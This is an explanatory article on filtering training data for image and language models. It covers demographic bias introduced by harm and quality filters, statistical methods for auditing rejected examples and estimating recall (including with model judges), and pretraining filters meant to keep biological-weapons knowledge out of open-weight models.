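For the final run, the team chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision, reasoning that it is much harder to make a model forget something than to teach it something new with more training. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the company's content policy.

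To check the filters, the team trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit content, the filtered model generally produced less explicit images than the unfiltered one. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced images of more men than women, and the filtered model produced images of men almost exclusively.

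OpenAI suggested two causes. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. To measure the shift on a larger scale, the team counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had used only the images, so the captions provided a separate check on what had been removed. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

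With those figures, an even split between the two words would become about 48% to 52%. That change seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed pictures of women more often in some categories than in others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

### Repairing the balance with weights

The team corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images each of groups A and B, and a filter passes 60% of A and 90% of B. The remaining images are then 40% A and 60% B. Weighting each image by one divided by its group's pass rate restores the even split.

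| | Before filtering | Kept | Weight per image | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 600 | 1.67 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 900 | 1.11 | 1,000 |

In training, the weight multiplies an image's loss, so a weight of 2 has about the same effect as including the image twice.

Calculating weights this way requires a list of groups, and it would be easy to leave one out, such as people in a particular body pose. OpenAI avoided this with a method similar to one in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019). The team trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. If *s* is the estimated probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is

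*w* = *s* / (1 − *s*).

This is the same ratio that underlies a quality classifier's ranking, with the unfiltered data in place of the trusted set. In the example, group A makes up 50% of the unfiltered data and 40% of the filtered data, so its weight is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. Group B's weight is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. Each is three-quarters of that group's weight in the table, so the balance between the groups is the same.

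The classifier must not be too accurate. If it could identify exactly which images the filter removes, it would give every remaining image the same score, and the resulting equal weights would leave the imbalance in place. The team therefore used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into comparable embeddings. The classifier could recognise broad categories of image without reproducing the filter's decisions.

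Fine-tuning the filtered model with these weights made it behave much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts where the team had seen bias. In the weighted captions, "woman" was 1% less frequent than before filtering and "man" 1% more frequent. (The company's post lists the two words in the wrong order, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* interprets the figures the same way.) The weights undo only the filter's change and don't correct the original data, which had already led the model to draw more male chief executives than female ones.

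Weights also cannot restore variety within a group. Suppose 200 of group A's original images showed people swimming and the filter removed all of them. Weighting can make the 600 remaining images count as 1,000, but none of them shows a swimmer from group A. This method would also tend to give a high weight to any sexual image the filter misses, because that image will resemble images the filter removed.

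According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI says this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to depict people who looked white, young and female, but so much else had changed since DALL·E 2 that this tendency can't be attributed to the filters.

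Stable Diffusion 2.0, another image generator, had a similar problem. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), an adult-content filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the data, and users found it harder to generate good images of people. The company loosened the filter and trained the model further on the resulting data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests filtering subgroups to different degrees to maintain diversity. This would keep real examples that weights can't replace, but more unwanted images would get through where the filter is looser.

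### Matching images to captions in DataComp

A filter can remove some groups more than others even if it doesn't target sex or violence. DataComp is a benchmark for choosing image and text data. Its raw collection, CommonPool, pairs web images with their *alt text*, the description a web page supplies for people who can't see the image. A popular filter uses CLIP to compare the two and keeps pairs with similar embeddings, on the assumption that a good caption matches its image. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs, kept the top 30%, and compared pass rates across groups.

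CommonPool doesn't record who appears in its images, so the researchers had to infer it. They searched the captions for identity words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman". They also ran Amazon's face-analysis software, Rekognition, on 100,000 images and studied about 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. As a second method, they used CLIP's embeddings to match those faces to a database of photographs of people who had reported their own gender and race.

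| Group | Inferred from | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | – | 30% |
| English captions | Language detection | 48% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | Keyword | 61% |
| Female faces | CLIP matching | 25% |
| Male faces | CLIP matching | 28% |
| Black female faces | CLIP matching | 29% |
| Black male faces | CLIP matching | 35% |

With Rekognition's labels, male faces had a pass rate 3.8 percentage points higher than female faces. Male images outnumbered female images by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The researchers call this *exclusion amplification* because the filter removes a larger share of a group that is already underrepresented. They found the same pattern for languages, with English rising from 36% of captions to about 57%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" also passed less often than those with other identity words.

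The pattern does not hold everywhere. About two-thirds of the faces were matched to White people in the database, but these passed less often than faces matched to Black or Latino people. Faces matched to Asian people had the lowest pass rate. The gender gap from CLIP matching is fairly uncertain. It is based on 608 of 2,444 female images passing and 847 of 3,070 male images passing, so sampling error alone could put the true gap between near zero and about 5 percentage points.

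The result for women also depends heavily on the method used to find them. Captions that mention women pass at twice the average rate, while images of female faces pass slightly less often than average. A keyword search mostly finds English captions that describe a person, and CLIP, which learned from English text, tends to give such captions high scores.

Hong and colleagues stress that their labels are not people's true identities and that face-analysis software makes more errors on some groups than on others. They also say that a gap in pass rates doesn't show that changing only the person's group would change the filter's decision. For example, images of one group might come more often from websites that write careful alt text. The filter still causes the change in the dataset, but it may be responding to that text. Consistent with this, stock-photo sites, which rely on descriptions to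 help people find pictures, had the highest pass rate of any category of website.

### Word lists and toxicity filters for text

C4, the web dataset filtered by rules, is an early example in text. Its creators dropped every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined 100,000 of the removed pages and found that only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual material. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list removed 42% of pages whose most likely dialect was African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

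Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports to see which filters developers use, then compared seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with roughly 103,000 documents. They tested two word lists (C4's list and HateBase, which covers racist and misogynist language), three toxicity classifiers, and two quality classifiers with Wikipedia and OpenWebText as their trusted sets.

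The researchers identified people named in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
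| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The five harm filters generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a systematic bias, though the difference was negligible for Perspective. These filters remove so little that they barely change the mix of people. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered samples and 21.2% after filtering with C4's word list, the harm filter with the largest effect.

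The quality classifiers remove far more text than the harm filters, and they remove mentions of men at higher rates than mentions of women. With the OpenWebText classifier, women's share of mentions rises to 24.7%. A developer who used both kinds of filter might therefore end up with a larger share of mentions of women than before filtering. The quality classifiers can't replace harm filters, though, because the OpenWebText classifier kept 69% of the sentences that a harm filter had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

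Some of what the harm filters removed looks like error. One of the five most frequent matches on the HateBase list was "married to", which appears in many biographies, and one of the top five on C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's first name. The occupations of the people described in the removed text suggest that not all of the removals were errors. Among Western women, the most common occupation in the removed text was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the full samples. For men, the occupations in the removed text were about the same as in the full samples.

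The method covers only people with Wikidata entries, and Wikidata has many more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. It therefore can't show what happens to text about private individuals or about a group as a whole.

### Bias or a difference in content

A pass-rate gap could mean that the filter makes more mistakes on one group, or that the group's material contains more of what the filter is supposed to remove. If a share *q* of a group's items are unwanted, the filter has recall *r* for that group, and it wrongly removes a share *f* of the group's good items, then

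share removed = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Suppose OpenAI's 6% and 14% were the shares of images of men and women that its filters removed, and that recall was perfect. The other numbers here are invented.

| | Unwanted | Good images wrongly removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Women, if the content differs | 10.5% | 4% | 14% |
| Women, if the filter errs more | 2% | 12% | 14% |

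The totals aren't enough to tell which of the explanations in the last two rows is right. But OpenAI also reported that most of the images it removed were acceptable. If that was true of the images of women, acceptable images made up at least 7 of the 14 percentage points removed for women, which is more than the entire 6% removed for men. The filters would then have wrongly rejected a larger share of the images of women. The images of women might also have contained more unwanted material, so both explanations could be partly right.

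The direct way to find out is to have people label samples of removed and kept items from each group, then calculate *q* and *f* for each group. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) comes close to this. It tests three unsafe-image classifiers on artistic nudes and counts every "unsafe" verdict as a mistake. Two of the three made significantly more mistakes on images of women than on images of men. This is better evidence of uneven errors than a pass-rate gap, although the images of women may have been more explicit.

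A filter that wrongly rejects pictures of women at a higher rate may not be reacting to gender. Acceptable pictures of women might show swimwear more often, which a classifier could confuse with sexual content whoever is wearing it. To test this, researchers could change only the person's apparent gender in a picture and see whether the score changes. Researchers have tested quality classifiers in much the same way by rewriting web pages in Wikipedia style. A weaker check is to compare groups within similar material. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western sources shrank and in some comparisons disappeared, so language probably explains part of it.

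Human labels can also mislead if they don't cover the right sample. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. The sample deliberately included extra cases where automated systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the filters are wrong overall. The students may also have used a different standard than a developer would, since they recommended keeping some escort advertisements so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. The 88.5% figure also combines all groups, so it doesn't measure whether the mistakes affect some groups more than others.

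In the same study, C4's word list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. If the other filters flag few sentences about transgender people, the word list's share will be high even if it rarely flags such sentences in ordinary text. Comparing the groups' overall pass rates would require counting the unflagged sentences too.

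## Examining rejected examples: the pose filter that dropped kneeling workers

To compare pass rates between groups, an auditor must know which group each dropped item belongs to, but usually nobody has labelled them. Hong and colleagues identified the groups using caption keywords and face-analysis software. Reusing labels that the filtering pipeline has already produced can be misleading, as a case from robotics shows.

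Gritt Robotics operates robots among the crews on solar construction sites. The robots have to detect workers who are kneeling behind a pile of material or bending over a panel, but the company's training data contained few examples of such workers. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) investigated whether these *low poses* were rare in the footage or whether a filter was removing them. If the filter was removing them, recording more video would help little, because the filter would drop most of the new examples too.

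### The filter and its first audit

Marking body joints by hand across months of video is expensive, so the company's pipeline estimates them:

1. A detector draws a box around each person and gives a confidence score. It proposed about 7,000 people.
2. A second model estimates where each person's joints are and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. The filter keeps people with a detection confidence of at least 0.5 and an average joint uncertainty of at most 150 millimetres.
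4. The pipeline turns each body upright, removes near-repeats from neighbouring video frames, and sorts the rest into fourteen groups of similar poses.

Of the 3,762 people who remained, 84 (about 2%) were in the two low-pose groups. The share was about 1% in the company's footage and 11% in images from outside sources.

For their first audit, the researchers assigned each rejected person to the nearest pose group. People in low poses seemed to pass the filter only 0.32 times as often as people in other poses. But most rejections were due to uncertain joint positions, and the researchers used the same joints to determine the pose group. If the estimator misplaces a standing worker's legs, the worker may both fail the filter and be counted as kneeling.

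The researchers tested for this by adding a similar amount of noise to the joints of people whose poses they trusted. About the same share of them then landed in the low-pose groups, although nobody's pose had changed. If noise moves 6% of standing bodies into those groups, a set of rejected workers who were all standing would appear to contain 6% low poses, nearly three times the share in the kept data. The first audit therefore couldn't show whether the filter was treating low poses differently, and the researchers excluded its result from their evidence.

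### Four other ways to spot a low pose

They then tried four other ways of identifying low poses. A ratio of 0.50 in the table means low poses passed the filter half as often as other poses.

| How the researchers identified low poses | Ratio of pass rates | Uses the estimated joints? |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the person's box relative to its height | 0.26 | No |
| Vertical span of the estimated skeleton | 0.43–0.47 | Yes |
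| Pose groups, with "up" estimated from the scenery | 0.66 | Yes |
| Classifier that looks at the cropped image | 0.50 | No |

The skeleton's vertical span still depends on the joints, but it doesn't use the pose groups. A separate error can arise because the pipeline normally treats the direction from people's ankles to their pelvis as up, which works for someone standing but can fail for someone kneeling. In frames with low poses, this direction differed much more from the one estimated from the scenery than in other frames, and sometimes the two were nearly opposite. Using the scenery removes this error, but the joints can still be wrong.

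Box shape doesn't depend on the joint estimates, and wide boxes still passed less often after the researchers accounted for box height, contact with the image edge and image source. But box shape and the filter can both be wrong for the same reason. If a pile of panels hides a standing worker's legs, the worker's box is also wide and the joints are harder to estimate.

The image classifier worked well on recordings outside its training data, but nobody has checked it on rejected people, who are probably harder to see. The paper also doesn't say where the classifier's training labels came from. If they came from the pipeline's pose groups, the classifier may have learned some of the pipeline's mistakes.

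All four methods give results in the same direction despite having partly different weaknesses, so the filter probably removes low poses more often than others, but how much more often is uncertain. If the ratio is 0.66, low poses went from about 3.3% of detected people before filtering to 2.2% after it. If the ratio is 0.26, they started at about 8%. This rough calculation ignores the removal of near-repeats, which also changes the share. Low poses were therefore probably uncommon among the detected people before filtering, and the filter probably made them rarer.

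Allowing more uncertainty in the joint estimates narrowed the gap, while changing the confidence threshold had much less effect. Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping a person's box for training the detector even when the joint estimates are poor, since a detector needs only the box. They haven't yet tested whether this improves detection.

### People the detector never found

Pass rates for this filter exclude anyone the first detector missed. To see whether pose affects detection, the team rendered 200 construction scenes in which they knew where everyone was. They ran YOLO11s, a small detector they had fine-tuned on 200 public images of construction sites. It found 55% of the 968 figures when they were standing. When the team put the same figures into poses from the pipeline's library, that share fell by about 17 percentage points.

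A crouching person is shorter in the image, which could explain the drop. The team checked this on 130 people who were clear of the image edges and didn't overlap others much. The gap in this group was 29 points. It fell to 18 points when the team shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and to 25 points when they enlarged the posed figures instead. Size explains some of the gap, but other effects of the pose, such as a less familiar outline, seem to matter too.

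The percentages may not carry over to real sites. Replacing the original human figures with new ones, all standing, raised detection by 17 points, as large an effect as changing the pose. A second detector, OWLv2, also did worse on the posed figures overall, but its results for the group of 130 were too uncertain to confirm a gap. The pipeline uses a third detector, so the simulation makes it plausible that low poses were lost at an earlier step, but it doesn't measure that loss.

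The audit also covers only one pose estimator, and nobody has labelled the rejected people by hand. The researchers list addressing both gaps as next steps. Hand labels would help most, and adding them would be a small job because the collection has only about 7,000 people.

### Labelling a sample from each pile

An auditor can have people label random samples of both the kept and the dropped examples, which avoids relying on the filter's own measurements. This requires saving the dropped examples. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, writes every rejected example to a file, along with the reason and the step that rejected it.

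The labellers shouldn't know whether the filter kept or rejected an item. Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for evidence, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that there is no limit to the possible error if labellers can guess the earlier decision.

Suppose a filter keeps 900,000 documents and drops 100,000, and people label 500 from each pile.

| | Pile | Labelled | Unwanted in sample | Estimated unwanted in pile |
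|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 900,000 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 18,000 |
| Dropped | 100,000 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 60,000 |

The filter removed an estimated 60,000 of 78,000 unwanted documents, so its recall is about 77%. Its precision is 60%. The other 40,000 removals are wrong rejections, about 4% of all the good documents. The same arithmetic gives the pass rate of a group: an auditor at Gritt would count kneeling workers in each sample instead of unwanted documents. (Many developers measure recall on a hand-built test set instead, which works only as well as that set represents the real data.)

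The recall estimate is uncertain, even with a thousand labels. Finding 10 unwanted documents in the 500 sampled from the kept pile is compatible with a true share of about 1.1% to 3.6%, or 9,800 to 32,800 documents in the whole pile. That uncertainty alone puts recall anywhere from 65% to 86%. The uncertainty in the dropped sample alone gives a range of only 76% to 78%.

Each labelled document from the kept pile stands for 1,800 documents, so finding one more unwanted document there would lower the estimate by almost two points. One more in the dropped sample would raise it by less than a tenth of a point. If *R* is the estimated recall, *k* and *d* are the unwanted shares in the kept and dropped samples, and *n* and *m* are the sizes of those samples, the standard error of *R* is approximately

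*R*(1 − *R*) √[ (1 − *k*)/(*nk*) + (1 − *d*)/(*md*) ].

Here the kept sample contributes 0.098 to the sum inside the square root, and the dropped sample contributes 0.0013. The auditor should therefore label more of the kept pile and less of the dropped pile. With 800 labels in the kept pile and 200 in the dropped pile, the standard error falls from 5.6 to 4.5 points. An equal split would need about 1,540 labels in total to reach the same standard error.

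In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) found that this 80:20 split gave a range reasonably close to the narrowest possible across a variety of simulated document searches. The split makes the estimate of precision less certain, because that estimate depends on the smaller sample.

Small samples can also make recall look too good. In an example from Webber, restated in the terms used here, 1,000 of the 2,000 dropped documents are unwanted, as are 3,000 of the 100,000 kept documents. True recall is 25%, but estimates from 100 labels per pile average 31%. About one time in twenty, the kept sample contains no unwanted documents, so the estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that this bias gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to label less.

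The standard-error formula is also unreliable when the counts are this small. In Webber's simulation of legal searches, 95% ranges based on a formula of this kind contained the true recall only 86% of the time. Webber recommends drawing many plausible totals for each pile, calculating recall for each draw and reporting the middle 95% of the results. Those ranges contained the true recall about 95% of the time.

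A sample from the whole collection has the same problem. A common sample size is 385 documents, which gives a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points for a simple percentage. In the million-document example, such a sample would contain only about 30 unwanted documents. Recall depends on those 30, so its margin of error is about 15 points.

### An audit that read both piles

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) audits both the examples a model accepted and those it rejected. A language model had labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. About 95% of the advertisements it marked as remote were remote according to their text, so checking only those would have made the model look excellent. But it had missed 55% of the jobs that employers listed as remote. About half of the missed advertisements had no text about where the work took place, so better reading alone could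 not have fixed those errors.

The misses were also systematic. The model tended to catch short advertisements that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs, and among comparable remote jobs, the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught.

The largest group in the audit was 28,500 advertisements that the model had not marked and that contained no keyword for remote work. Readers checked 336 of these and found no remote jobs. When a random sample of *n* items contains no hits, the true share is probably below 3/*n*, in this case 0.9%, so the group could still contain about 250 remote jobs. Based on an earlier, smaller sample, it could have contained more than 900. Farahat used a first round of reading to decide how to divide the remaining labels, and gave more to groups that were large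 or had more variable errors.

### Sampling where mistakes are likely

A random sample of the items a filter kept will contain mostly good ones. An auditor can find more unwanted items by sampling more heavily where they are likely, such as just inside the filter's threshold. To estimate how common they are among all the kept items, the auditor then corrects for the uneven sampling by counting an item with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth as much.

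*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a Reserve Bank of Australia simulation that compared ordinary random sampling with taking 60 items from each of ten score bands. Both methods estimated recall about correctly on average, but sampling by band cut the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

Pinterest samples in a similar way every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing items partly by a risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. In a simulation, a less accurate risk score made the estimate less precise but did not bias it.

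This works only if every item has some chance of selection. Relying heavily on the score can also widen the range. In one of Pinterest's simulations, an extreme setting made it 2.9 times as wide as the normal setting did, because a few low-score items carried very large weights. Those low-score items include the filter's most confident mistakes, which an auditor would particularly want to find.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) reduced this risk by first dividing the data into groups, then using scores only to choose items within each group. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did 1.65 times as well, measured by squared error. But on a dataset of handwritten digits, sampling by score alone did better than the combined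 method.

### When a model judge does the labelling

A model judge could label far more items than people can, but it makes mistakes of its own. The earlier formula for the share of a group that a filter removes, *qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*, also gives the share of a pile that a judge flags. Here *q* is the unwanted share of the pile, and *r* and *f* describe the judge instead of the filter. Solving for *q* gives

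*q* = (flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges, using hand-labelled examples to estimate *r* and *f*.

Suppose a judge with 90% recall wrongly flags 2% of good documents. In the earlier example, it would flag 3.76% of the kept pile and 54.8% of the dropped pile. Without correction, those figures would give an estimate of 62% for the filter's recall. The correction recovers the true shares of 2% and 60%, which give the true recall of 77%.

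The corrected recall is sensitive to *f* because more than half of the judge's flags in the kept pile are false alarms. It is 68% if the auditor wrongly believes that *f* is 1%, and 88% if the auditor believes it is 3%. Measuring *f* that precisely takes many hand labels, because finding 10 false alarms among 500 good documents only narrows *f* to between 1.1% and 3.6%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when *r* is close to *f*, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in customer-service-style transactions. If such a judge flags nothing, bounding the true failure rate still requires separate human labels.

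### Judges that share the filter's mistakes

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the data it labels as in the hand-labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and listed this assumption as a limitation. The assumption is especially doubtful in a filter audit, because the unwanted items in the kept pile are the ones the filter missed, and the judge may miss them too.

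Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If one is wrong on a share *a* of the false claims, the other on a share *b*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong on a share

*ab* + *ρ* √[ *a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*) ].

Suppose a filter misses 10% of unwanted items and a judge misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.5% of the items, so the judge catches 95% of what the filter let through. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both miss 2.2%, and the judge catches only 78%. In the worst case, both miss 5%, and the judge catches half.

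A correlation of 0.26 is realistic because it is the average the researchers found between models from different families when small classifiers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The correlation within families was 0.36. Yet switching to models from different families only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly.

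Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a strong overlap in errors even between judges of different designs. One judge, Jev, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. When Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human labels, ordinary language-model judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the human labels, which would make all the judges look wrong together.

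Shared errors make a filter look better than it is. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) describes the same effect in medicine, where a test appears more accurate than it is if the reference test tends to fail on the same patients. If the judge with 90% recall catches only 50% of the unwanted documents that the filter kept, an auditor who uses 90% for both piles will calculate a filter recall of 86% instead of 77%.

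Measuring the judge's error rates separately in each pile avoids this. Another option is *prediction-powered inference*, which doesn't need those rates. The judge labels the whole pile, and people label a random sample from it. The auditor then adjusts the judge's figure by the average difference between the two sets of labels in the sample. For example, suppose the judge flags 3.8% of the kept pile. In a sample of 500 documents, it flags 19, but people find only 10 unwanted. The difference is 9 in 500, or 1.8 points, so the adjusted estimate is 2%. Farahat corrected the job labels this way within groups of similar jobs. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased if the share of unwanted items differs between the hand-labelled sample and the pile, so each pile needs its own sample.

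Using a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction may not save human effort. Lee and colleagues compared it with having people label the same number of items directly from the data being measured. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on votes between chatbot answers to make the corrected estimate more precise than direct labelling, though one was on an easier benchmark. Judges need to be even more accurate when the items being counted are rare. By their formula, when 2% of a pile is unwanted, a judge that is equally accurate on good and unwanted items must be right more than 98% of the time to beat direct labelling.

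## Removing dangerous and unwanted content before training

Labelled samples show how often a filter errs, but not how much its errors affect the model. To measure that effect, researchers can train one model on the filtered data and another on the original data, then compare the models' knowledge or outputs. OpenAI did this with two image generators to check its DALL·E 2 filters. The comparison requires at least one extra training run, and it doesn't show which documents the filter misclassified.

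Filtering out dangerous knowledge matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can train such a model further, which often undoes safeguards the developer added after the main training. It should be harder to give the model knowledge it never acquired. Some developers still filter only for broad categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaving detection tailored to individual harms for later.

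### A word list followed by a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that is close to the dangerous kind. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions.

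Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics. The team dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, which left a list of 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further checks, as about 92% of the web documents did.
2. A classifier scores the remaining documents. The team built it by training ModernBERT, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. The filter drops a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105.

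Because the classifier processes less than a tenth of the documents, building and running the whole filter added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

The low threshold reflects a preference for wrongly removing documents over wrongly keeping them. In the final part of the training data, the two stages together removed 5.0% of documents, while the word list alone removed 9.4%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages would have removed 2.0%.

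O'Brien and colleagues give error rates for the word list but not for the classifier. On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. With web documents added, recall was 98.2% and precision 44.0%. But those documents came from pages the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to catch every unwanted one. The test therefore doesn't measure how many web pages cover the same topics without using the listed terms.

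The precision figures don't apply to web text either, because more than a third of the test documents were unwanted. The list flagged 8.4% of the web documents in the training data, while the classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, would have removed 0.9%. If 0.9% were the true share of unwanted documents, the list's precision on web text would be at most about 11%.

The team did not measure either stage's errors on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work. They did look at a few randomly chosen documents that the two-stage filter had removed. These included a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from reverse engineering. Removing non-technical pages about the pandemic was a common mistake, and most of the documents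 the filter removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked harmless.

### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gets 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second test, which measured the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together.

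| Filter for web text | Filter for final data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

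With each of the four filters, the models scored at about chance when the answer options were hidden, but 9 to 12 points above chance when the options were visible. They may have learned something from documents the filters missed or from ordinary biology, or they may have used shortcuts that remained in the questions.

Filtering barely changed the general score, which averages four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Scores on one of the four, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, varied between 47% and 54% with no clear pattern, so a difference of a point or two in the average is weak evidence about which filter is best. The wrong rejections may still have done damage, because a model could know less about how the pandemic affected businesses without scoring lower on any of these tests.

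The researchers then trained the models further on text about the unwanted topics to see how quickly the knowledge came back. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly weakened the other models' safeguards.

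O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for someone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred. They expect collecting good training text to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, and no combination of safeguards in the study withstood every attack. The models were small and far from the best of their size, and the tests covered only factual knowledge in one field, which is part of what a person would need to cause harm.

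Later results on the durability of filtering are mixed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at other tasks, and the effect grew with model size. However, further training on relevant data restored the lost performance with a modest amount of compute, even in the largest model. The researchers estimate that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would also take little compute for anyone who already had suitable data, which makes the availability of such data more important than the number of training steps.

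### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only one sentence is unwanted. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering individual tokens instead. They removed medical content, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. One of their example pages is about a water-saving greenhouse but mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A token filter can remove the words about disease and leave the rest of the page for training.

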